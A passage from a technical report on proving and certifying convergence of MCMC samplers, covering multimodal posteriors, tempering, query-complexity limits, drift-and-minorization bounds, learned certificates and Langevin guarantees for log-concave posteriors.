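To leave the near mode, the chain must pass through the region around θ = 6.38, where the two components contribute equally to the density. The near component's density there is lower than at its peak by a factor of e^20.4, since 6.38²/2 is about 20.4, so the barrier is 20.4 nats (natural-log units) high. A chain in equilibrium inside the mode spends time at each place in proportion to the density, so it is at the barrier on roughly one step in e^20.4, or 7 × 10⁸. The crossing time therefore grows roughly exponentially with the barrier height. If the far mode were at 24 instead of 12, the barrier would be about 74 nats and a crossing would take on the order of 10³² steps.

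This rule captures the exponential but not the factor in front of it. A more general argument uses conductance, which measures how easily a chain leaves a region A in the long run. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, define it as

$$\Phi(A)=\frac{\Pr(\theta_t\in A,\ \theta_{t+1}\notin A)}{\pi(A)\,(1-\pi(A))}.$$

Conductance limits the spectral gap, which is one minus the factor that multiplies the slowest-decaying part of the chain's error at each step. For a reversible chain, the gap is the smallest value, over all functions f, of half the mean squared change of f in one step divided by the variance of f. If f is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, that ratio is exactly Φ(A), so the gap is at most Φ(A).

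In the example, let A be everything below 6.38. By numerical integration, the flow out of A is about 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ per step. A chain in the near mode therefore leaves about once in 1.4 × 10⁸ steps, five times sooner than the rule's estimate, because a single N(0,1) step can jump across part of the barrier. A chain in the far mode returns after about 1.4 million steps. The conductance is 7.2 × 10⁻⁷. To estimate the harm probability to within 10% (one standard error), a single chain would have to visit the far mode about 200 times, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps.

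Two wide regions joined by a narrow corridor also have low conductance, even if the density is constant throughout. A low value for one region proves that the chain is slow, but high values for a few regions don't rule out a low value elsewhere. An analyst who doesn't suspect a mode at 12 has no reason to try the region below 6.38.

In one dimension, a sampler can move between two modes 12 apart by proposing steps of size 12. In twenty dimensions, with the modes the same distance apart, a random step of the best possible size lands in the bulk of the other mode less than once in a billion tries.

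### More starting points, and symmetry

Spreading out the starting points means that no chain has to cross between modes, but the user finds a mode only if some chain starts in its basin of attraction, the region from which chains move into that mode. A basin that spans a tenth of the range in each of ten coordinates contains on average one in 10¹⁰ uniformly drawn starting points. A mode with a basin this small can still hold half of the posterior probability if its peak is tall and narrow. Woodard and colleagues warn that the Gelman-Rubin diagnostic, the original R-hat, works very poorly when some modes have much smaller basins than others.

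Even if the chains find several modes, they don't show how much probability each holds. Kernel Stein discrepancies, which score a sample using gradients of the log density, are also nearly insensitive to the weights of well-separated modes.

Sometimes the user can locate other modes from a symmetry in the model. A model that sorts data into five unnamed groups, with the same prior for each, has 120 copies of every posterior mode that separates the groups, because reordering the labels leaves the numerator of Bayes' rule unchanged. The user can sample one copy and shuffle the labels of each draw at random, and can prove from the formula alone that the copies then have exactly the right weights. But shuffling finds only copies of modes the chain has already visited, and it would not help in the two-mode example, which has no such symmetry.

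### When tempering works

Tempering lowers the barrier by raising the posterior density to a power β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the 20.4 nats become 2.0, and a Metropolis chain crosses in a few hundred steps. Parallel tempering runs one chain at each of several values of β, ending at β = 1, and now and then proposes that two neighboring chains exchange states. If the chain at β is at x and the chain at the larger value β′ is at x′, the sampler accepts the exchange with probability

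$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(x')}\right)^{\beta'-\beta}\right).$$

The hot chains, those with small β, find new modes, and exchanges between chains pass states from those modes to the chain at β = 1, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Simulated tempering instead uses a single chain and moves β up and down.

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, prove that both tempering methods mix fast under four conditions. They call mixing fast if the spectral gap shrinks at most polynomially as the problem grows, and slow if it shrinks exponentially.

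1. At every temperature, the chain mixes fast within each mode.
2. The hottest chain moves quickly among the modes.
3. Distributions at neighboring temperatures overlap enough for exchanges to succeed.
4. No mode loses too much of its probability on the way from β = 1 to the hottest level.

If the modes are symmetric copies of each other, each keeps the same share at every temperature and the fourth condition holds automatically.

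Two bell curves of equal width also satisfy all four conditions, even with unequal weights. In M dimensions, the result of Woodard and colleagues requires about 2M temperatures and a weight ratio that grows at most exponentially with M. The two-mode example has this form. Heating also increases the share of the smaller, far mode, because it replaces the weights 0.99 and 0.01 with numbers proportional to 0.99^β and 0.01^β. At β = 0.1, that share is about 39%.

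The theorem describes how the number of steps needed grows with the problem, but its constants are too large to certify a run. The lower bound on the spectral gap for parallel tempering contains the factor 1/(2¹²(N+1)⁴J³), where J is the number of modes and N+1 the number of temperatures. With two modes and ten temperatures, this factor is 3 × 10⁻⁹, and every other factor can only reduce the bound. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for runs much shorter than 3 × 10⁸ steps. In the one-dimensional example, the plain Metropolis chain would already have crossed to the far mode by then.

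### Modes of unequal width

In their companion paper, Woodard and colleagues examine two equally weighted bell curves in M dimensions with standard deviations σ₁ > σ₂. The ratio of the narrow mode's probability to the wide one's at power β is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\right)^{M(1-\beta)}.$$

The plotted example has M = 35 dimensions, σ₁ = 6 and σ₂ = 5. The narrow mode holds about half of the probability at β = 1, but only 4% at β = 0.5 and 0.3% at β = 0.1. With 350 dimensions, its share at β = 0.5 would be around 10⁻¹⁴.

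The hot chains move freely but almost never enter the narrow mode, while the cold chains can't cross the barrier. Woodard and colleagues prove that tempering is then slow for any number and choice of temperatures. They define a region's persistence as the fraction of its probability that it keeps under heating, and they show that low persistence also explains an earlier proof that tempering fails on the Potts model, a physics model of interacting particles. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2025) say in *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* that tempering from the prior to the posterior has the same weakness.

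Users of tempering usually check that neighboring chains exchange states often and that the hottest chain moves around well, but both checks can pass here. Modes can easily differ in width, since the data may fix the parameters tightly near one mode and only loosely near another.

### What any method needs to know

A better algorithm can't remove the difficulty if it only evaluates the posterior's log density and its gradient at chosen points, as most sampling software does. Lee and Santana-Gijzen describe a 2018 proof by Ge, Lee and Risteski for slightly altered mixtures of two Gaussians with different widths. It shows that the number of evaluations any such algorithm needs to come within a constant total variation distance of the target grows exponentially with the dimension.

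He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, determined how the number depends on the required accuracy. They consider all distributions in d dimensions whose mean squared distance from the origin is at most M and whose log density has a gradient that changes by at most L per unit of distance. To guarantee a total variation error of at most ε, the algorithm needs

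$$\left(\frac{LM}{d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{\Omega(d)}$$

evaluations, where Ω(d) means at least a constant times d. For small ε the exponent is about d/2. With LM = d, as for a standard bell curve, 20 dimensions and ε = 0.01, this comes to roughly 10²⁰, ignoring a constant in the base.

The proof constructs distributions with a mode that is hard to find. It starts from a base distribution and marks out many balls that don't overlap. For each ball, it defines a new distribution by adding probability of about ε inside that ball. Outside the ball, the new density is the base density up to a constant factor, so evaluating it there doesn't reveal where the extra probability lies. The algorithm therefore has to evaluate points in almost every ball. More balls fit when they are small, but a small ball needs a steep bump to hold probability ε, and the limit L rules out steep bumps. He and Zhang therefore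 first raise a ring of the base distribution to a plateau, so that a gentle bump on top of it is enough.

They also give an algorithm whose number of queries has the same form, so the bound is tight up to the constant in the exponent. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) gives a similar positive result. Its algorithm combines reverse diffusion, which turns noise into samples step by step, with reweighting of the draws, and the number of queries it needs is polynomial in everything except the dimension. A posterior with two or three unknowns may therefore be feasible to sample even if it has many modes.

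Searching for the modes first doesn't avoid the need for exponentially many evaluations. He and Zhang show that finding a point whose log density is within 1 of the maximum can take even more evaluations than sampling, by a factor that grows faster than exponentially in d when LM is proportional to d. The highest peak may be so narrow that it holds almost no probability. An optimizer still has to find that peak, even though a sampler could miss it with little error.

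These worst-case results apply to algorithms that use only point evaluations. An analyst also has the model's formula, which may contain a symmetry or, as in the faulty-part model, an explicit switch for a fault.

### One known point per mode

Lee and Santana-Gijzen sort the extra information, which they call advice, by strength. Without advice, guarantees exist only for special families of distributions, such as mixtures of shifted copies of a single well-behaved shape.

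The strongest kind of advice is a set of draws from the target itself. If the target is a mixture of m pieces and the chain mixes fast within each piece, then about m/ε² draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The user starts a chain at a randomly chosen draw and runs it until it has mixed locally. The chain doesn't need to move between modes, because the starting draws already represent them in nearly the right proportions. This suits generative modeling, where a dataset provides the draws, but in Bayesian inference such draws are what the user is trying to obtain.

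Between these extremes, the user has one point near each mode, perhaps from repeated runs of an optimizer, and can use these points to propose leaps between modes. In the two-mode example, a proposal to add 12 is accepted about 1% of the time from the near mode, and a proposal to subtract 12 is almost always accepted from the far one, so the sampler gives the modes the right weights. But if one mode is twice as wide as the other in each of 50 dimensions, a leap from a typical point of the narrow mode is accepted with probability about 10⁻⁷, because the shifted point lands too near the center of the wide mode, where little of that mode's probability lies.

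The Annealed Leap-Point Sampler (ALPS), which Tawn, Moores and Roberts introduced in 2021, cools the distribution instead of heating it. At the coldest level, the known modes are narrow spikes with nearly the same shape, so leaps between them succeed. The chain then moves back through broader levels to the posterior. ALPS treats each mode as approximately Gaussian to keep the weights balanced along the way.

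Lee and Santana-Gijzen's variant, Re-ALPS, drops that approximation. It multiplies the posterior density by a weighted sum of bumps, one centered at each known point. The bumps are narrowest at the coldest level and widen at each level until they are flat, so the last level is the posterior itself. At each level, the algorithm uses its own draws to estimate how much probability belongs to each bump, then sets the weights to keep the modes balanced. Ordinary tempering fails because a mode can lose nearly all its probability at an intermediate level, and this balancing prevents that.

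Lee and Santana-Gijzen prove that the output is within total variation distance ε of the posterior, with high probability, after a running time polynomial in the number of modes, the number of levels, 1/ε, the local mixing time and 1/c. Here c is the smallest share that the correct mode holds when the posterior is tilted toward one of the known points. It can't exceed the smallest mode weight, so it is at most 0.01 in the two-mode example. The running time is for an idealized continuous process, and the theorem doesn't state the polynomial explicitly. They don't recommend the algorithm in its current form as a replacement for ALPS.

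For a user who wants a certificate, the larger obstacle is the theorem's assumption that every mode has a point. If the optimizer missed a mode, the theorem no longer applies, and nothing in the run would reveal this. The theorem also requires exactly one point per mode. The paper leaves open whether one random draw from each piece is enough when each piece has a single log-concave peak (one whose log density curves downward everywhere).

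### What to report after an incomplete search

A run provides evidence only about the regions it visited. An analyst who found only the near mode in the two-mode example can report the distribution of θ given that θ is below 6, but not the probability that θ is below 6. The report should therefore list the modes found, how the analyst chose the starting points, and how many searches ended in each mode.

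The counts can support a modest statistical claim. Suppose an analyst lists the modes found in a first batch of searches, then runs M more from independent random starts, and all of them end in modes on the list. Then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/M of such starts would lead anywhere else. In the two-mode example, one in ten starts from the prior leads to the far mode, and 30 new searches would all miss it only 4% of the time. Fewer than one in a billion starts from N(0,1) leads there, so even a million searches would almost certainly miss it. The claim would be correct in both cases, but it bounds the share of starting points that lead to missed modes, not the posterior probability of those modes. A second search that draws its starts the same way adds little, and Matsui Smola makes the same point about pilot runs that agree.

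To bound the missed probability itself, the analyst needs an argument about the model. Let U be the unexplored region, p its prior probability, ℓ an upper limit on the likelihood there, and Z₀ the part of the normalising constant that comes from the explored region. The posterior probability of U is then at most

$$\frac{p\,\ell}{Z_0+p\,\ell},$$

which for the faulty part is the earlier bound of 0.101. The bound is certified if ℓ and a lower limit on Z₀ are, and a harm claim must then allow for that much missed probability on top of the estimate. It becomes useless when there are many observations and the only available limit on the likelihood is a crude one. With 100 yes-or-no observations, each of which has probability 0.5 throughout the explored region, Z₀ is below 10⁻³⁰. If the analyst knows only that ℓ is at most 1, the bound is practically 1 unless the prior probability of U is also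 tiny.

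## Proving a mixing bound by drift and minorization

Diagnostics are computed from a run's output. A mathematician can instead use the rule that generates the chain to prove, before any run, that a stated number of steps brings the chain within a stated distance of the posterior. The classical proof uses two inequalities, a drift condition and a minorization condition. Rosenthal's *Minorization Conditions and Convergence Rates for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (1995) combines them into a bound with no unknown constants.

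### How the two conditions bound the distance

The drift condition needs a function V ≥ 0 of the chain's position, which one can think of as an energy. For some λ < 1 and some finite b, it requires that

$$E[V(X_1)\mid X_0=x]\le \lambda V(x)+b\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Where V is large, one step multiplies it by roughly λ on average, so the chain keeps returning to the small set, the region where V is at most some level d.

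The minorization condition requires that the next-step distributions from all points of the small set share a common part. There must be a number ε > 0 and a probability distribution Q with

$$P(x,A)\ge \varepsilon\,Q(A)\quad\text{whenever }V(x)\le d,$$

for every event A, where P(x, A) is the probability of stepping from x into A. A step from the small set is then equivalent to tossing a coin that lands heads with probability ε. On heads the next point is a draw from Q, wherever the chain was, and on tails it comes from the rest of P(x, ·).

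The proof uses a coupling, which is two copies of the chain run together. One copy starts where the user starts. The other starts at a draw from the posterior, so its distribution is the posterior at every step. Nobody could run the second copy in practice, but the proof only requires that it exist. When both copies are in the small set, one coin is flipped for both. If it lands heads, they move to the same draw from Q and stay together from then on. If it lands tails, or if either copy is outside the small set, they move independently until they meet.

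The total variation distance at step k is at most the probability that the copies haven't met by then. After j joint visits to the small set, they are still apart with probability at most (1−ε)^j, and the drift condition limits the probability of fewer than j joint visits. Rosenthal's theorem puts the two together. If both conditions hold and d > 2b/(1−λ), then for any r between 0 and 1 and any starting distribution ν,

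$$\|\mathcal L(X_k)-\pi\|\le(1-\varepsilon)^{rk}+\left(\alpha^{-(1-r)}A^{r}\right)^{k}\left(1+\frac{b}{1-\lambda}+E_\nu V(X_0)\right),$$

$$\alpha^{-1}=\frac{1+2b+\lambda d}{1+d},\qquad A=1+2(\lambda d+b).$$

The left side is the total variation distance between the distribution of the k-th point and the posterior. On the right, the first term covers the case where the two chains make about rk joint visits without meeting, and the second covers the case where they make too few joint visits.

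The requirement on d makes α⁻¹ smaller than 1. Whenever at least one copy is outside the small set, the expected value of 1 + V(X) + V(Y) after one step is therefore at most α⁻¹ times its current value, so the copies tend to return to the set. The bound uses b/(1−λ) in place of the posterior mean of V, which the user doesn't know. Averaging both sides of the drift condition over the posterior, where X₀ and X₁ have the same distribution, shows that this mean is at most b/(1−λ).

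### A chain whose true speed is known

Rosenthal's first example is a Gibbs sampler, a chain that updates one unknown at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the others. For two correlated Gaussian unknowns, and with their means set to 0, the second unknown follows the rule

$$X'=\tfrac12X+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise}\sim N(0,\tfrac34).$$

The chain's long-run distribution is N(0,1), because each step quarters the variance and adds 3/4, which leaves a variance of 1 unchanged. The distance to that distribution roughly halves at each step.

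With V(x) = x², the average of V after one step is x²/4 + 3/4, so λ = 1/4 and b = 3/4, and d must exceed 2. Rosenthal takes d = 3, which makes the small set the interval from −1.73 to 1.73. From its two ends the chain draws from bell curves centered at ±0.866, each with standard deviation 0.866. Their overlap is the probability that a bell curve lands more than one standard deviation from its mean, so ε is 0.317. The other constants are α⁻¹ = 13/16 and A = 4. With r = 0.1, the theorem gives

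$$\|\mathcal L(X_k)-N(0,1)\|\le 0.964^{k}+0.953^{k}\,(2+x_0^2).$$

For a chain that starts at 3, this bound falls below 0.01 after about 155 steps, although the chain actually needs only 7. Widening the small set makes joint visits more frequent but ε smaller, and the best compromise is near d = 4. With r = 0.15, that choice reduces the 155 steps to 113. The extra steps take negligible computing time.

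In the two-mode example the bound is much looser, but the method has to account for the far mode, because the drift condition must hold at every point, visited or not. Take the Metropolis chain with N(0,1) proposals and V(θ) = θ². From θ = 12 the chain stays nearby, and the average of θ² after one step is slightly above 144. The drift condition therefore holds only if b > 144(1−λ), so d > 288 and the small set stretches beyond ±16.9. Steps from its two ends overlap with probability below 10⁻⁶³, so the theorem guarantees convergence only after more than 10⁶³ steps, while a chain that starts at 12 really needs about six million. Deriving the bound still shows the analyst that something is wrong, which four chains stuck near 0 would never reveal.

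### A bound for real data

Rosenthal's other example uses real failure counts from ten pumps at nuclear power plants. Each pump has its own failure rate, and all the rates depend on one shared parameter. Each iteration of the Gibbs sampler redraws the shared parameter first and then the ten rates. The sampler's future therefore depends only on the sum S of the current rates, which makes the problem one-dimensional.

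The sum tends toward about 6.5, so Rosenthal measures energy by (S − 6.5)² and takes 4 ≤ S ≤ 9 as the small set, which gives ε = 0.14. The result is

$$\|\mathcal L(X_k)-\pi\|\le 0.976^{k}+0.951^{k}\left(6.2+(S_0-6.5)^2\right).$$

A run that starts at S₀ = 6.5 is within 0.01 of the posterior after 192 steps, so the analyst can justify a burn-in of that length. Because the bound falls geometrically, only 664 steps are needed to bring the distance below 10⁻⁷. The analyst can run many separate chains of 664 steps and keep only the last point of each. These points are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, with 10⁻⁷ added for the remaining bias. With enough chains, the analyst can then check a harm limit of 10⁻⁶.

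Rosenthal computed the drift constants by numerical integration over a fine grid of values of S, so strictly the proof holds only up to the numerical error. Interval arithmetic could remove this limitation. The constants also apply only to the data from these ten pumps, so new data would need a new calculation.

Rosenthal also considered using the entire space as the small set, which would remove the need for a drift condition. In this model, the transition distributions from all points share a common part, but the ε he could prove was extremely small. With a drift condition, the analyst needs to prove overlap only where the chain spends most of its time.

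### Why the bounds worsen with dimension

If we run n independent copies of the halving chain as one chain in n dimensions, the distance still halves at each step. With V(x) = ‖x‖², λ stays at 1/4, but b becomes 3n/4, so d must exceed 2n. Opposite ends of the small set therefore get farther apart as n grows, and ε can be at most 0.41 for n = 1, 0.0098 for n = 10 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for n = 100.

*On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization* (Qin and Hobert, 2020) examines how much a better V could help, using a theorem by Baxendale that rests on very similar conditions. For the ten-dimensional chain, a standard drift function with tuned constants gives a bound that shrinks by a factor of 0.99993 per step, while the true factor is 0.5. By that bound, cutting the distance a hundredfold would take about 66,000 steps, but it actually takes 7. The paper also proves that no choice of V and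 small set can bring the bound's factor below 0.922.

A bound of this kind uses a few constants, such as λ and ε. Many chains share the same constants, and the bound must hold for the slowest of them. Qin and Hobert construct a very slow one. It walks down a staircase of m steps, and at the bottom it either stops for good, with probability ε, or jumps back to the top. Baxendale's formula is nearly exact for this chain, so no formula with the same inputs could be much tighter.

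They also show that a small set can't be rare under the posterior if the drift condition is to be strong. Together these facts imply that every such bound on the factor is at least

$$\inf_C\,(1-\varepsilon_C)^{1/\lfloor 1/\Pi(C)\rfloor},$$

where Π(C) is the posterior probability of the small set C, ε_C is the largest ε that works on it, and the brackets round down. A good bound needs a set that is both probable and compact. In ten dimensions, a ball that holds just over half of the probability has radius 3.06, and two points on opposite sides of it have next steps that overlap by at most 0.078. That gives the 0.922, and other sets do no better. In 100 dimensions, the same calculation means that any bound of this type demands more than 200 million steps for a hundredfold reduction.

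Qin and Hobert find the same weakness in MALA, the gradient-guided sampler from Matsui Smola's experiment, when the posterior has independent, identically distributed coordinates. The best obtainable factor approaches 1 faster than any power of the dimension allows, although other evidence suggests that the sampler itself slows down only polynomially. (For posteriors with a single log-concave peak, other proofs give much better step counts.)

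Looking several steps ahead avoids the problem in principle. *Supplement to “Minorization conditions and convergence rates for Markov chain Monte Carlo”* (Rosenthal, 1995) extends the theorem to minorization over several steps. In the ten-dimensional example with d = 25, one step gives an ε of at most 0.004. After five steps, the centers of the five-step distributions all lie within 0.16 of the origin, and ε is about 0.6. But this calculation uses the exact five-step distribution, and Qin and Hobert note that working out conditions over several steps is usually impossible for realistic MCMC chains.

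### Leaving out the bad states

Yang and Rosenthal (2023), in *Complexity Results for MCMC Derived from Quantitative Bounds*, trace part of the trouble to drift functions that are lowest where the posterior has almost no probability. A standard Gaussian in p dimensions concentrates in a thin shell of radius about √p, but ‖x‖² is smallest at the origin, so the small set is a full ball, including an interior with almost no probability. They instead use (‖x‖²/p − 1)², which is near zero on the shell. With this function and a minorization over several steps, they show that a Gaussian Gibbs sampler much like the one above mixes within a number of steps proportional to log p.

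Sometimes the drift is weak only in an unlikely region of the state space. Yang and Rosenthal study a Gibbs sampler for n noisy measurements of n different quantities, whose true values vary around a common mean with unknown variance σ_A². If σ_A² is close to 0, the sampler draws all n values close together, which makes the next σ_A² small as well. The chain leaves such states slowly, so no λ below 1 satisfies the drift condition everywhere. An earlier analysis of the same sampler with the usual method implied a burn-in that grows exponentially with n.

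Their remedy requires the drift condition only on a "large set" R₀ that excludes the states with σ_A² near 0. The price is two extra terms in the bound,

$$k\,\pi(R_0^c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(X_i\notin R_0),$$

which limit the probability that either copy leaves the large set within k steps. For a start computed from the data, and if the measurements vary by clearly more than the noise explains, the full bound is

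$$C_1\gamma^k+C_2\frac{k(1+k)}{n}+C_3\frac{k}{\sqrt n},\qquad \gamma<1.$$

As n grows, the last two terms vanish for any fixed k, so the number of steps needed stays constant. The old bound required exponentially many steps largely because of how it was proved.

The user still has no certificate for a particular dataset. Yang and Rosenthal don't compute the constants, which they say would take stronger assumptions on the data and tedious work. The last two terms also grow with k, so the bound doesn't go to zero as the run gets longer. Even if C₃ were only 1, a bound of 0.01 after ten steps would need a million measurements.

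### Learning the drift function with a neural network

Finding a good V by hand takes skill and a simple chain. Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2024), in *Deep Learning for Computing Convergence Rates of Markov Chains*, train a neural network to find it. They start from the contractive drift condition of *Computable Bounds on Convergence of Markov Chains in Wasserstein Distance* (2023), which replaces the pair of conditions by a single one. Write a step of the chain as a random function f, so that the next point is f(x), and let Df(x) be the factor by which f stretches or shrinks small distances around x. The condition is

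$$E\left[Df(x)\,V(f(x))\right]\le V(x)-U(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

with V and U positive and bounded away from zero. If V is also bounded, the Wasserstein distance to the posterior after n steps is at most C·rⁿ, where r = 1 − inf U / sup V and C depends only on V, U and the first step.

For the halving chain, Df is 1/2 everywhere. With U = 1, the constant function V = 2 satisfies the condition exactly and gives r = 1/2, which is the true rate. For a chain started at 3, the theorem guarantees a Wasserstein distance below 0.01 after nine steps, which is the number the chain needs. The same V works in 100 dimensions, because the argument doesn't require two distant copies to land on the same point. But this is a Wasserstein bound, so a harm claim still needs a margin.

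In less regular chains V has to vary, and Qu and colleagues represent it with a neural network. Training directly on the inequality would give biased gradient estimates. They prove that if the inequality has a solution, so does the corresponding equation, and they instead train the network to minimize the squared difference between the equation's two sides. Two independent draws of f at each training point give an unbiased gradient estimate. They use the method to compute bounds for queueing networks and for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

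A trained network solves the equation only approximately, but the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every point. Qu and colleagues therefore test it at M random points, with N simulated steps at each, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds everywhere up to an error ε. In d dimensions, M is of order log(1/ε)/(δε^d). For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ten dimensions, this is about 5 × 10¹¹ points, before any constant factor. The verification needed for a proof therefore becomes impractical in high dimensions, even if training does not.

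The method also assumes a bounded region and a locally Lipschitz function f, meaning that nearby points stay near each other after a step. The usual form of a Metropolis step breaks the Lipschitz assumption, because a tiny change in x can turn an accepted proposal into a rejected one. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover most of the samplers in this report.

### Certificates from a learned proposal

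Independence Metropolis-Hastings draws every proposal from a fixed distribution q. With weights w = π/q, the density of a move from θ to a different point θ′ is min(q(θ′), π(θ′)/w(θ)), which is at least π(θ′)/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. The minorization condition therefore holds on the whole space with ε = 1/w_max, and the distance after k steps is at most (1 − 1/w_max)^k. The user needs only an upper bound on w_max, not a drift function. Since the weights average 1 under q, w_max is at most e^C, where C is the difference between the largest and smallest log weights, from which the unknown normalising constant cancels.

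*Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates* (Hu, 2026), a preprint, builds two certificates on C. Its proposal q comes from a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that turns draws from a standard bell curve into approximate posterior draws. Hu uses 2/(1+e^C) as a lower bound on the spectral gap, but this value can exceed the true gap. Suppose q puts 1% of its probability on a region where the weight is ten times as high as elsewhere, so e^C is 10. The chain leaves that region with probability 0.099 per step and enters it with probability 0.01, so the gap is 0.109, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.182. The safe bound is e^−C, here 0.1. Hu's figures are never more than twice the safe ones, so comparisons between flows largely hold, but the reported gaps are not proven bounds.

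The covering certificate evaluates the log weight at many points spread over a ball that holds 95% of the bell curve's probability, then adds an allowance for how the log weight may vary between them. Hu's formula gives a largest hole of radius 1.3 for 200,000 points in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 4.3. On a banana-shaped test posterior, the certified gap falls from 0.152 in two dimensions to 0.020 in five, 0.003 in ten and practically 0 in twenty. Hu lists the certificate as vacuous at ten dimensions, though a valid gap of that size would still guarantee convergence within a few thousand steps. The reported gaps are not valid, however, because the allowance uses the steepest slope seen at the sampled points instead of a proven limit on the slope. Hu proves that any method that only evaluates the weight at points needs some such allowance.

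The other certificate covers only part of the space. The user draws points from the proposal, discards those with the most extreme log weights, 1% at each end, and computes C from the rest, which Hu calls the core. With 95% confidence, the core holds at least 98% of the proposal's probability within the ball. This works in any number of dimensions because the user only has to estimate the distribution of one number, the log weight. The guarantee applies to a different chain, which stays in the core and targets the posterior restricted to it. Hu estimates how much posterior probability the core holds but leaves a proof to future work.

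Hu tested the core certificate on three flows trained for the same ten-dimensional banana.

| Flow | Acceptance rate | C on the core | Hu's gap | e^−C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained (8,000 passes over the data) | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Under-trained (200 passes) | 0.84 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Network too small | 0.86 | 3.38 | 0.07 | 0.034 |

Acceptance rates would barely distinguish the flows, while the good flow's certified gap is at least ten times as large as the others'. But this contrast depends on the trimming. If the user discards 5% at each end, Hu's gaps become 0.93, 0.55 and 0.58, and the two bad flows look acceptable.

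Hu also reports that, in a 20-dimensional logistic regression, the core gap predicts the chain's effective sample size to within 7% when 10% is trimmed at each end. The prediction is 0.190 effective draws per step, and the observed value is 0.178. With 1% trimming, the prediction is more than ten times too low. With 10% trimming but e^−C in place of Hu's formula, it drops to about 0.105.

Neither certificate would detect the missing mode in the two-mode example. If the flow has learned N(0,1), the log weight varies by less than 10⁻²² over the ball, so both certificates give a gap of practically 1. Hu's scheme counts this as full certificate success. The estimate of the core's posterior probability doesn't help either, because it reweights draws from the same proposal. For a heart-disease dataset, Hu trained the flow on draws from a MALA chain, so any mode the chain missed would also be missing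 from the flow and from everything computed with it.

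## Using the guarantees for log-concave posteriors

Drift and minorization proofs need a function built for the particular chain. For log-concave posteriors, two numbers that describe the curvature of the log density can replace that function, and an analyst can often compute both from the model's formula.

### Checking the curvature of a model

The posterior density is proportional to e^(−f(θ)), where f is minus the logarithm of the numerator of Bayes' rule. The posterior is strongly log-concave if f curves upward at a rate of at least some m > 0, everywhere and in every direction. It is smooth if the gradient of f changes by at most M per unit of distance. When f has second derivatives, the two conditions mean that every eigenvalue of ∇²f(θ), the matrix of second derivatives, lies between m and M at every θ. The condition number is κ = M/m. For a Gaussian posterior, κ is the largest variance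 in any direction divided by the smallest.

Bayesian logistic regression predicts yes-or-no outcomes from vectors of covariates x_i. The probability of "yes" is σ(x_iᵀθ), where σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)). If each coefficient has the prior N(0, τ²), then

$$\nabla^2 f(\theta)=\frac{1}{\tau^2}I+\sum_i \sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\bigl(1-\sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\bigr)\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

The factor σ(1−σ) lies between 0 and 1/4, so the analyst can take m = 1/τ² and M = 1/τ² + λ/4, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. With τ = 1 and λ = 36, this gives m = 1 and M = 10. The calculations below use these values for a model with ten coefficients.

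The check can fail because no valid m or no valid M exists. With a flat prior, the curvature of the logistic model falls to 0 far from the peak, so no m > 0 works. In Poisson regression, a model for counts, the curvature contains e^(xᵀθ) and grows without limit, so no M works. In the two-mode example, the second derivative of f is 1 at the near peak but −35 at the barrier, so again no m > 0 works.

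### Langevin and Hamiltonian steps

The unadjusted Langevin algorithm repeats the step

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-h\,\nabla f(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi_k,$$

where h is the step size and ξ_k is fresh noise from N(0, I). The gradient pulls the chain toward the peak and the noise spreads it out. As h shrinks, the path approaches the Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion whose long-run distribution is the posterior. For any fixed h, the long-run distribution is slightly wrong. If the posterior is N(0,1), the chain settles at a variance of 1/(1−h/2). At h = 0.1 that is 1.053, which puts 50% too much probability beyond 4.

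The Metropolis-adjusted version, MALA, treats the new point as a proposal θ′ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(\theta')\,q(\theta\mid\theta')}{\pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid\theta)}\right),\qquad q(\theta'\mid\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta'-\theta+h\nabla f(\theta)\|^2}{4h}\right).$$

The ratio must include q because a step toward the peak is more likely than the step back. With this correction, the long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

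Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) adds a momentum r, which it redraws from N(0, I) at the start of each iteration. It then simulates a particle sliding over the surface f, in L small steps of size s:

1. Change r by −(s/2)∇f(θ).
2. Move θ by s·r.
3. Change r by −(s/2)∇f(θ) again, at the new θ.

At the end of each simulated path, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo compares the energy H = f(θ) + ‖r‖²/2 with its starting value and accepts the new point with probability min(1, e^(H_start − H_end)). A perfect simulation would keep H constant, so rejections come only from simulation error. With one leapfrog step (L = 1) and a step size s satisfying s² = 2h, the procedure is MALA. Longer paths help because a random walk with steps of length 1 takes about a hundred steps to get ten units away, while a particle that keeps its direction takes ten.

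### A bound with explicit constants

For the unadjusted algorithm, Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2017), in *User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient*, prove a bound that a user can evaluate before the run. If h is at most 2/(m+M), then after K steps in d dimensions

$$D_K\le(1-mh)^K D_0+\frac{1.65\,M\sqrt{hd}}{m}.$$

Here D_K is the Wasserstein-2 distance (W₂) between the distribution of the K-th point and the posterior. It is the square root of the smallest average squared gap over all ways of pairing draws from the two distributions.

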